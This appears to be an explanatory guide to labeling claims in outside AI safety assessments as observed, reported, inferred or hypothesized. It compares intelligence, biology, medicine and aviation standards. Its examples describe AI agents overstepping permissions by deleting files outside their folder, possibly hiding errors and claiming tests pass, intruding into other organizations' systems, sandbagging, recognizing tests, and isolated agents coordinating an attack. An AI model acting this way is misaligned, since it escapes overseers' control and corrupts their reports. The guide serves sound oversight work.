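# Labeling what was observed, inferred or hypothesized in external AI safety assessments

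## What outside assessors can see, and four kinds of claim they make

An external assessment is an evaluation, review or investigation of an AI system by people outside the company that built it. Assessors test what a model can do, check the company's argument that the model is safe, or work out what happened after something went wrong. Their access is nearly always partial, covering only some of the relevant models, records, documents and staff. Their reports therefore mix things they saw, things the company told them, conclusions they drew and explanations they only suspect. These can look the same in print. A report might state that "the agent deleted a log file", "the company restored the file within an hour" and "the agent was hiding a mistake", and readers couldn't tell from the wording which of these anybody had checked.

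A label marks a single claim with its evidential status, which is the kind of support the claim has. Four statuses cover most of what assessors write: observed, reported, inferred and hypothesized.

### Who assesses, and for whom

Few external organizations assess the most advanced models. One of them, the nonprofit METR, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK government's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Demand is about to grow because six companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

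The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three uses that developers have for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming the developer's own tests and reasoning, testing the same safety claims by independent methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. In a LessWrong post, a writer at the AI safety group Redwood Research who posts as Buck makes a simpler distinction between generating facts and analyzing evidence. A team generates facts when it attacks a model's safeguards, and analyzes evidence when it reads the developer's safety argument and judges whether it is sound. Most of the evidence that analysts use came from somebody else, so their reports will contain far more second-hand material and need labels more.

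The readers also vary. A developer may print an assessor's summary in its system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model, where regulators, journalists and the public read it without the developer's background knowledge. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, adds two more groups of readers in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that rival developers learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, and that independent scientists cannot join the debate on safety standards without evidence they can interpret for themselves.

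### Four forms of access

The most familiar arrangement is testing through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The assessor sends the model questions or tasks and reads its responses. Often the model works as an agent. It issues a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and issues the next command. The log of one such run is called a transcript. It lists the agent's actions and their results, and often includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model wrote before each step. This text can be very informative, but it is model output, not a recording of the computation that led to the action. Some interfaces show outsiders only a summary of the chain of thought.

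Outside assessors cannot see much of what they are assessing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a checklist of assumptions that METR had asked Anthropic to confirm. The list included the assumptions that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently lower a dangerous capability, that no undisclosed tool or setting brought out further abilities, and that the interface showed raw reasoning. A tester who has only the model's outputs cannot determine whether any of these assumptions is true.

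In a second arrangement, assessors review the developer's own report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of that report. A careful reader can find gaps in an argument, or conclusions that go further than the data, but cannot tell whether the safeguards run as described. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents show intended designs rather than actual operation, and that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

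Assessors may also answer a question from data that the developer supplies. For the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days of API access, and real engagements often combine forms of access in this way. The weakness of supplied data is that it may be incomplete, and the omission need not be deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Only while assembling material to share with METR did staff notice that the scan had missed a set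 of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. An outsider who received the original collection would have had no obvious reason to think it incomplete.

The deepest form of access is working on the company's premises, or at least inside its systems. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. An embedded assessor can look for records instead of waiting for them, and can ask several people the same question. The assessor still can't see events that nobody logged or anything the company itself has failed to find.

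Redaction affects the reader more than the assessor. It is the removal of information from a published report, usually at the developer's request and usually because the information is commercially sensitive or could help someone misuse a model. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Jurkovic and colleagues, who saw much less, published with no redactions. Giving an assessor more access can therefore widen the gap between what the assessor knows and what the reader can check.

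For the same reason, two reviews of one document may need to be read differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another part of the report that Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed, but its reviewers also had extensive non-public data. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale, AI Assurance Levels, that grades whole audits, whereas labels apply to individual claims. A single engagement can produce all four kinds of claim.

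### Observed, reported, inferred, hypothesized

Suppose a company sets its coding agent to repair a failing test. During the run, the agent deletes a log file outside the folder it was supposed to work in. The company calls in an assessor and provides the transcript without the chain of thought, along with written answers to the assessor's questions.

A claim is *observed* if the assessor directly saw what it describes in a record, test result or model output and can cite the place. For example, a transcript contains a command to delete the log file, and a folder listing two steps later no longer includes that file.

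A claim is *reported* if the developer or another party stated it and the assessor did not check it independently. For example, the company might write that the agent's permissions barred it from changing anything outside its own folder, but the assessor never saw the settings.

A claim is *inferred* if the assessor concluded it from observed or reported facts and stated the reasoning. For example, an assessor can infer that the permissions the company describes were not in force for the deletion command, because they would have blocked the deletion and it went through.

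A claim is *hypothesized* if it offers an explanation that fits the evidence but that no one has shown to be better supported than its rivals. For example, the agent may have deleted the log to hide an earlier error, to free space on a full disk, or because it mistook it for one of its own leftover files. The assessor has no evidence that distinguishes between these explanations.

If the agent's last message reads "all tests now pass", the assessor has observed that the agent wrote this, not that the tests pass. Weak evidence also weakens any inference based on it. Suppose the assessor concludes that no records were lost because the company says it restored the file. That conclusion loses its support if the company's statement is wrong.

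A claim's status also depends on the observer. The company's engineers may have looked at the permission settings, so the claim is observed for them but reported for the assessor. Readers depend on the assessor's word even for what the assessor observed. Cotra accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should have to trust evaluators' judgment calls as little as possible. Buck similarly distinguishes trusting an assessor who states a plain fact that readers cannot check from trusting one who says things look fine on the basis of undisclosed facts.

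### Why "reported" needs a status of its own

An assessor with full access could check most of a company's statements directly and report the results as observations. When access is partial, many statements remain unverified, and the main conclusion sometimes depends on them. This is unlikely to change soon. Buck suspects that in the period of greatest risk, third parties should generate only a fairly small share of the relevant facts, with the companies reporting the rest.

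Without a separate label for what a company says, assessors have to put its statements under another one. Labeling a statement "observed" implies that they checked it, and labeling it "inferred" implies that they reasoned their way to it. The difference matters even when everyone acts in good faith. During METR's 2025 review, Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. A report written between the two answers would have been wrong on a point that affects how far anyone can rely on the model's reasoning text. A "reported" label would not have corrected the error, but it would have shown readers which claim to question.

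### Status is separate from confidence

Confidence is how likely the author thinks a claim is to be true. The four statuses do not rank claims by confidence from observed claims down to hypotheses, and the invented incident contains counterexamples to such a ranking.

| Status | Little doubt | Real doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The transcript contains a delete command | The deletion happened at 14:02, by the timestamp of a machine whose clock had drifted |
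| Reported | The company uses the agent for its own software | The company knows of no similar case |
| Inferred | The described permissions were not in force for that command | The company's other agents had the same gap |
| Hypothesized | None | The agent meant to hide an error |

The inference that the permissions were not in force is close to certain, more so than the observed time of the deletion. It would hold even if the company was mistaken and had never set such permissions. The empty cell marks the one place where a claim's status does limit confidence in it, because once the evidence clearly favors one explanation over its rivals, that explanation is an inference and should be labeled as one.

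Some observations are unreliable in practice. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting notice. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a SHADE-Arena result for Claude Opus 4.6, then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than the published figure. That figure was still observed, although it was a poor measurement.

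Negative findings cause more trouble, because "we found none" is easily taken to mean "there are none". After its first scan, Anthropic had observed three incidents in the transcripts it searched. The conclusion that there were only three was an inference, and it was false. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by a model, and the review found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. The conclusion that there were no others is still an inference, though a much stronger one.

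Developers' reports tend to state how confident the developer is in a claim, but not whether the claim was observed, inferred or hypothesized. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, call one danger "very unlikely" and others "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A reader can't learn from these words whether anyone outside the company looked at the underlying records.

An assessor can also agree with a conclusion but find the argument for it weak. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but it found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

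A claim's importance is a separate property, defined by how much the overall finding would change if the claim were false. METR grades its disagreements by importance, as minor, significant or critical, according to whether they would change the report's key conclusion. In the invented incident, the exact spelling of the delete command is observed but hardly matters. A regulator may most want to know the motive, which is only hypothesized.

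A claim's status describes how the assessor handled that one claim, and it is separate from the source's reliability, which depends on the source's record over many statements. An unchecked answer from a careful and candid company still counts as reported. A transcript from a company with a history of misleading regulators still supports observed claims about what the transcript contains, although the assessor has good reason to ask who handled the file before it arrived.

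## Labeling systems from other fields and from AI reporting

Intelligence analysts, biologists, doctors and accident investigators all write reports that combine observations with conclusions. Each field has rules for marking which is which, some of them decades old. AI researchers have proposed their own rules since 2025, but these are for grading whole tests or audits rather than single claims.

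### Information, assumptions and judgments in US intelligence

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programs in which they expressed confidence without explaining it, and the estimate turned out to be wrong. According to the National Intelligence University, this estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 prompted Congress to require checks on the quality of analysis, including how well analysts express uncertainty. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, put the requirement into practice with Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current text of the directive is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later technical amendments.

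Directive 203 requires analysts to separate underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument. Judgments are conclusions that analysts draw from the information, their analysis and their assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, or when an assumption fills an important gap in the information, analysts should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were false.

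In the invented incident where a coding agent deleted a log file, the delete command in the transcript is information. The claim that nobody altered the transcript before the assessor received it is an important assumption. The conclusion that the permissions were not in force for that command is a judgment.

The directive also defines seven expressions of likelihood: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%). ODNI uses "confidence" separately, to describe how solid the basis for a judgment is. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An assessor following this rule might write: "It is very unlikely that the company lost any records. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it depends on one written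 answer."

Analysts also have to identify and assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, name indicators that would make one of them more likely. For example, if the disk was nearly full when the agent deleted the log, it is more likely that the agent was freeing space.

The company's description of the agent's permissions would also count as information, like the transcript. To tell the two apart, readers need the source details covered by a companion directive, ODNI's number 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. Analysts add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a particular judgment depends on one, and they should cite the most original source they can use. They also describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its access to the facts, its motives, its age, and whether it might be trying to deceive.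 For the permissions, they might note that the person who described them manages the agent's settings, that the company has an interest in the answer, and that the assessor never saw the settings.

ODNI also strongly encourages a statement about the sources as a whole, covering which matter most and where they support or contradict each other. The agency must keep a record of any short-lived source, such as a phone call or chat session, for at least a year. AI assessors could adopt this record-keeping rule unchanged, since they often learn things in interviews.

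Agencies keep the full version on file but remove the sourcing information from anything they publish, so the public sees judgments without knowing what they depend on. AI assessments should not copy this practice, because many of their readers have only the public version.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Directive 206 has analysts describe a source in words, whereas the Admiralty Code grades it. The British Admiralty's naval intelligence staff used the code in the Second World War, and NATO forces still use a version of it. An officer gives each piece of information a letter for the source and a digit for the content.

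| Letter | The source is | Digit | The information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

The letter reflects the source's record over many statements, and the digit reflects only the statement at hand. An unreliable source can therefore supply something that others confirm (E1), and an excellent one can pass on something improbable (A5). The officer uses F or 6 when there is no basis for judging the source or the statement, so these are not the worst grades.

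Suppose the company states that it restored the log file within an hour. The company's earlier answers have mostly held up, so it gets a B. If the assessor has nothing to compare the statement with, the full grade is B6. If an outside backup provider then shows the assessor its own record of the restoration, the grade becomes B1. A statement from a second employee who had read the same internal dashboard would not be enough for a B1, because both statements would come from one source.

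### Evidence codes in biology

The Gene Ontology is a shared system in which biologists record what genes do. Each entry, called an annotation, links a gene to a term such as a function or a location in the cell, and must include a code for the kind of evidence behind it. Of the systems from other fields, this is probably the closest to labeling claims as observed, reported or inferred, because each code applies to a single statement.

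The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six categories:

| Category | What supports the annotation | Example of a code |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | A physical experiment in the cited paper | Inferred from Direct Assay (IDA) |
| Phylogenetic | Evolutionary descent, traced to genes with experimental annotations | Inferred from Biological aspect of Ancestor (IBA) |
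| Computational | Computer analysis of the gene's sequence or other data | Inferred from Sequence or structural Similarity (ISS) |
| Author statement | A statement by the authors of the cited work | Traceable Author Statement (TAS) |
| Curator statement | The judgment of the person making the annotation | Inferred by Curator (IC) |
| Electronic | An automated method, with no manual review of the annotation | Inferred from Electronic Annotation (IEA) |

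If researchers locate a protein in the cell by staining it with fluorescent antibodies, the annotation gets the code IDA, short for "Inferred from Direct Assay". The word "inferred" applies even to a direct assay because the researchers saw a pattern of light and concluded from it where the protein was. Similarly, an assessor observes a benchmark score and has to infer the model's capability from it.

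PANTHER's *Confidence Codes*, from a database of gene families, explains the two codes for author statements. A traceable statement comes from a review article, textbook or dictionary, while a non-traceable one typically appears in a paper, and the curator can't trace it to any publication. AI assessors could similarly distinguish a company that cites an internal test report, which they could ask to see, from one that only asserts the result.

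Some codes also require contributors to state what they based the inference on. EcoliWiki's *Help:Gene Ontology*, a guide for contributors to a wiki on *E. coli* bacteria, tells anyone who infers a gene's function from similarity to name the sequence or structure that the gene resembles. If the function assigned to that sequence or structure turns out to be wrong, biologists can find the annotations that relied on it.

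The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes*, in a version last reviewed in 2018, warns against using the codes to measure quality, because methods under one code vary in reliability and researchers can apply a method well or badly. If a paper uses several methods, curators may make several annotations with different codes instead of picking the best one. The consortium's *Best Practices* likewise advises people who test predictions of gene function not to exclude annotations that have a valid code.

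The 2018 version has eight categories instead of six, and it lists IBA under similarity codes, while the other guide lists it under phylogenetic evidence. The code is the same in both, which is a good reason to record the code as well as its category.

The electronic code would be useful in AI assessments. It marks annotations that curators have not reviewed one by one and that generally nobody can trace to an experiment. Anthropic similarly relied on a model to review flagged transcripts in its search for security incidents. Readers would want to know that a model classified a transcript as harmless and that no person read it.

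### Certainty ratings in medicine

Medical guideline writers, by contrast, need to judge how far to trust a whole body of research. Many of them use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence about one outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low.

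Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, evidence that addresses a somewhat different question ("indirectness"), imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavorable studies went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely distortions would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

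Suppose several randomized trials suggest that a drug prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 patients, but the margin of error runs from 25 strokes prevented to 5 extra strokes caused. Reviewers would probably lower the rating from high to moderate for imprecision. If the trials enrolled only people under 60 and the guideline is about people over 80, they might lower it again, to low. They note each reason beside the rating, so a reader who disagrees with one reason can see how it changed the rating. The strength of the resulting recommendation is rated separately, as strong or weak, because it also depends on costs and on what patients value.

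The evidence in AI assessments is very often indirect. For example, a test of an early version of a model, or of a version without its safeguards, is indirect evidence about the product the public will use.

### Facts, analysis and conclusions in accident reports

Air accident investigators show the status of a claim by which part of the report they put it in. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the international standard for these investigations, divides the final report into four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The analysis should use only information that already appears in the factual part, so readers can check each step of the argument against the evidence.

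The 2012 French report on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, separates recorded data from inference. Its factual part includes the flight recorder data, which show the airspeed reading dropping suddenly and the autopilot disconnecting. The recorders did not measure ice in the speed sensors. Investigators inferred in the analysis that ice crystals had blocked the sensors, and in the conclusions they called this explanation likely.

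The arrangement works well for someone who reads the whole report. A journalist who quotes one sentence from the conclusions leaves its label behind.

### Machine-readable provenance

Tracing a claim back to its evidence in a long report is slow, but software can do some of the work if the links are in a standard form. One such form is *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. It describes provenance with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organization or running software. "Agent" usually has a narrower meaning in AI.

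Suppose a company won't share a chain of thought but has a model write a summary of it for the assessor. The provenance of the summary would look like this:

```
entity(reasoning)
entity(summary)
activity(summarizing)
agent(summarizer)
agent(company)
used(summarizing, reasoning)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarizing)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, reasoning)
wasAssociatedWith(summarizing, summarizer)
actedOnBehalfOf(summarizer, company)
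```

The first five lines name the things involved. The next three record that the summarizing step used the reasoning text and produced the summary, and that the summary derives from the reasoning. The last two assign responsibility to the summarizing model and to the company on whose behalf it ran. If the assessor concludes from the summary that the agent wanted to free disk space, the assessor can record that finding as another entity derived from the summary. A program can then trace the finding back through these links and alert readers that it depends on a summary and not on the original text.

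Derivation needs its own line in the record because an activity can use one thing and produce another without the first affecting the second. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The standard does not define when one entity is derived from another, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

PROV defines three special kinds of derivation. A quotation repeats some or all of an earlier text, and a revision is a new version of an earlier text. The third kind links later material to a primary source, which somebody with direct experience produced at the time. PROV has no specific types for summaries, paraphrases and redacted copies, but users can add their own. An assessor should add these types, because to a reader a summary, paraphrase or redacted copy differs greatly from a quotation.

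W3C calls a set of provenance records a bundle and treats it as an entity with its own provenance, so that readers can find out who wrote the records and when. This matters in the example if the company supplied the records, because the assessor would then have only the company's word that the summarizing model worked from the complete reasoning text.

### A checklist for AI test results

Developers' system cards, also called model reports, often omit test details that readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how testers got the model to perform at its best, how the model performed, how humans or other baselines performed, and how the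 developer interpreted the results. Each criterion is marked satisfied (1 point), partially satisfied (half a point) or not satisfied (0 points).

One criterion is how well a report conveys statistical uncertainty. A report earns partial credit for giving a confidence interval or a similar measure, and full credit if it also states the number of test runs and presents the figures clearly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 gave no confidence interval for the model's 59% score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals for its version of this test but no human scores for comparison.

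Readers could also easily draw a false conclusion from the 59%, even though the figure was correct. An older model, o1, had the same score, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a format that requires them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI's report did state the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder one only afterwards. But someone who read only the report had little reason to suspect that o3 would do better than o1 in a harder format.

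Of the 23 criteria in their summary, Reed and colleagues found 16 that at least one report met in full or in part. No report met the other seven, which included providing sample test questions and stating concretely what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A report can comply with it and still describe a very bad test, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice. The criteria on interpretation come closest to labeling an inference, since a developer must explain how much particular tests contributed to its conclusion about risk to get full credit. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer for this requirement, the developer grades each source of evidence as primary, important, supporting or minor. One of the "important" sources is internal testing that the developer says it cannot describe in detail. The grade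 shows how much the conclusion depends on that testing, but readers have to trust the developer about the results.

### Why an assurance level cannot replace labels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. Auditors at higher levels get more access, take longer, and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Duration | Reliance on the company | What auditors could still miss |
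|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Auditors take its statements largely at face value | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, but assume that their samples are representative | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Auditors directly verify all material parts of the safety argument | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
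| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Auditors allow for active attempts to deceive them | Completely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

A level indicates how thorough an audit was overall, but not what each of the auditors' claims is based on. In the paper's sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure. If they reran the tests, they observed the scores. For the release procedure, they might have observed dated approvals, inferred from a completed checklist that the approvals took place, or heard about them from a manager. Auditors at AAL-2 review documents and interview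 staff, so any of these is possible, and the level doesn't show which one happened.

A higher level doesn't make every claim in the report stronger either. An auditor who spends three weeks testing a model at AAL-1 has directly observed its answers, just as an auditor at AAL-4 would have. The AAL-1 auditor may also accept, without checking it, the company's account of how it trained the model. After several years inside a company, an AAL-3 team might still have only a hypothesis about why an agent deleted a file. A single grade for METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 would not distinguish METR's own tests from the scores Anthropic supplied.

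Labels cannot replace assurance levels, though. Auditors might examine a company's safest product, report only accurate observations, and never learn of a riskier model that the company uses internally. Labels would not reveal this omission, because they apply only to claims in the report. Brundage and colleagues propose an audit report that would address this by stating the assurance level, the scope of the audit, and any exclusions with the reasons for them.

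### How the systems compare

| System | What gets labeled | Categories | Are source and content graded apart? | Are inference steps recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | Statements in an intelligence report | 3, plus 7 bands of likelihood | No | Partly: key assumptions and supporting reasoning |
| Directive 206 | Sources | None fixed; descriptions in words | It covers only sources, without grades | Partly: links from judgments to sources |
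| Admiralty Code | A piece of information | 6 letters and 6 digits | Yes | No |
| Gene Ontology | A single annotation | 6 or 8 groups, with over 20 codes | No grades | Partly: some codes require the premise |
| GRADE | The evidence on one outcome | 4 | No | Partly: reasons for each change of rating |
| Accident reports | Passages, by their place in the report | 4 parts | No grades | Yes, in the analysis |
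| PROV | Items of evidence and what happened to them | 3 types, plus relations | No grades | Partly: links, without the reasoning |
| STREAM | The reporting of a test | 28 criteria, 3 grades | No | Partly: how tests support the conclusion |
| Assurance Levels | A whole audit | 4 | No | Not by the level, but in the audit report |

Most of these systems lack a category for an unchecked statement by the party under examination. Directive 203 would class both the company's answers and the transcript as information, and an accident report would put both in its factual part. The Admiralty Code grades the company and its statement, but a grade of B2 could describe either a log that the assessor read or a manager's recollection. The Gene Ontology has codes for author statements, but they were made for scientists writing about genes, not for a company answering questions about its own safety.

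The agent's motive for deleting the log would be hard to label in almost any of these systems. The Gene Ontology has no code for an explanation that competes with others. A 3 in the Admiralty Code, "possibly true", doesn't record the rival explanations, and GRADE applies to a body of studies, not a single event. STREAM would not cover the incident because it applies to benchmark tests and excludes even red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Directive 203 does best because it requires analysts to discuss the alternatives, but it has no separate label for a hypothesis, so one could be reported as a judgment.

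PROV is the only one of these systems designed to record each change to a piece of evidence before it reaches the assessor. In the other systems, a reader could mistake a summary of a chain of thought for the original unless the writer mentions the difference in a source description. However, PROV has no built-in way to express how well the evidence supports a claim, so its provenance records can be identical for an accurate and a misleading summary, or for a sound and a poor inference.

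## How to label a claim, step by step

Labeling often involves splitting a draft sentence into several shorter ones. Suppose the assessor investigating the deleted log file has written, "The agent deleted a log outside its folder to hide an earlier error, but no records were lost." Eight steps turn this sentence into claims that a reader can weigh separately.

1. Split the sentence into single claims. This one has four: the agent deleted the log, an earlier command had failed, the agent wanted to hide the failure, and no records were lost. Stop splitting when all parts of a claim depend on the same evidence.
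2. Name the record behind each claim, precisely enough that someone with the same access could find it. The deletion and the failed command are at particular steps of the transcript. The claim about lost records depends on the company's written answer that it restored the file.
3. Ask what the assessor did to that record. Reading a transcript from start to finish is different from searching it for keywords, sampling it, or having a model summarize it. Here the assessor read the whole transcript but only received the company's answer.
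4. Write down the inference step as a sentence with "because" in it. No records were lost, because the company restored the file and the restored copy was complete. The draft never mentioned the second premise, and the company never stated it.
5. List rival explanations. The agent may have wanted to free disk space, or it may have mistaken the log for one of its own leftover files.
6. Assign the status: observed, reported, inferred or hypothesized.
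7. State confidence separately, in its own sentence or column.
8. Say what evidence would change the label.

| Claim | Status | Confidence | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the log | Observed | Almost certain | Signs that someone altered the transcript |
| An earlier command had failed | Observed | Almost certain | Signs that someone altered the transcript |
| The agent wanted to hide the failure | Hypothesized | None stated | The chain of thought, or a record of free disk space |
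| No records were lost | Inferred, with a reported premise | Likely | A comparison of the restored file with an independent backup |

The assessor can now rewrite the sentence: "The agent deleted a log outside its folder after an earlier command failed. We don't know why. The company told us it restored the file. If the copy was complete, no records were lost."

Published sentences can be harder to split. METR wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, was a low-risk incremental improvement, that it had no risk-critical changes to its affordances, architecture or training incentives, and that its 50% time horizon was between 75 and 350 minutes. A 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it from test runs, so it is inferred from observations. Testing a model reveals little about its architecture or training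 incentives, and OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR, so OpenAI probably reported that part. "Low-risk" is inferred, apparently from the other two claims and from METR's earlier finding about similar models. The sentence opens with "We believe", so readers can't tell which claims were inferred and which were reported.

Naming the record behind a claim is useful even when nobody disputes the claim. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research even though Anthropic's report gave weak support for it. METR relied on later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated any key area of research. Readers who want to check the conclusion need to know which evidence to look at.

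### How status passes along a chain

Most conclusions depend on other conclusions, and an assessor can label every early step correctly but still overstate the last one.

A conclusion that depends on a reported premise should be labeled as inferred, even if observed facts also support it, and the label should name that premise. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes such a conclusion about GPT-5. METR measured the model's capabilities, and an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist then made METR more confident that neither result was misleading. The test scores are observed, but the conclusion about what the model can really do is inferred from those scores and partly from OpenAI's answers.

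An assessor can test whether a conclusion needs a premise by removing the premise and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The inference about the agent's permissions depends only on what the company's description of them says, which the assessor read. It doesn't require the description to be true, so it has no reported premise.

A conclusion that depends on a hypothesis is also a hypothesis. If the agent deleted the log to hide a failure, it may well hide other failures, but an assessor who labels that conclusion an inference is treating the agent's motive as established. The exception is a conclusion that follows from all the plausible explanations. The agent's permissions failed to keep it inside its folder whether it was hiding something, freeing space or tidying up, so the assessor can label that an inference.

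A claim's status can also improve. If the assessor later opens the permission settings, a reported claim about them becomes an observed one, and the assessor should review every conclusion that relied on it. Repeating a claim doesn't change its status, so a company statement that appears in three documents is still labeled as reported.

### How doubt accumulates

A label doesn't show how much doubt has built up along a chain of inference. Suppose that "no records were lost" depends on three premises, each with a probability of 90%: the company restored the file, the copy was complete, and no program tried to write to the log while it was missing. If the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. On the US intelligence agencies' scale, each premise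 is "very likely", but the conclusion is only "likely". With seven such premises, the probability would be about 48%.

Premises in a real assessment are often not independent, for example because one engineer supplied several of them. In that case, the assessor should multiply by the probability of the second premise *given that the first is true*. If an engineer who is right about the restoration is 98% likely to be right about the copy too, and the third premise is still independent, the result is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.9, or about 79%.

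An assessor who doesn't know how the three premises are related can still set limits on the probability that all of them are true. It can't be higher than the probability of the least likely premise, which is 90% here. It also can't be lower than 70%, which is 100% minus a 10% chance of being false for each of the three premises. If nobody has checked whether the premises are independent, publishing "70% to 90%" is more honest than publishing "73%".

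These figures give the probability that this argument works, not the probability of its conclusion. The records might have survived for another reason, such as a second copy that nobody mentioned. So if the conclusion follows from the premises, it is at least as probable as the premises all being true.

Several separate arguments for one conclusion can make it more probable than any of them could alone. Anthropic uses this structure in part of its August 2026 risk report to argue that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, in which a model has harmful aims across most situations without its developer noticing, is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training, the models' actual training, and an alignment assessment. The headings of these claims use the weaker terms "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

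The main claim is thus stronger than any of the four arguments supporting it. That is legitimate if the arguments would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could undermine several of the arguments at once.

### A worked example: how complete were METR's transcripts?

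In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on a copy of the agents' message board and a set of transcripts, both from OpenAI. The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered.

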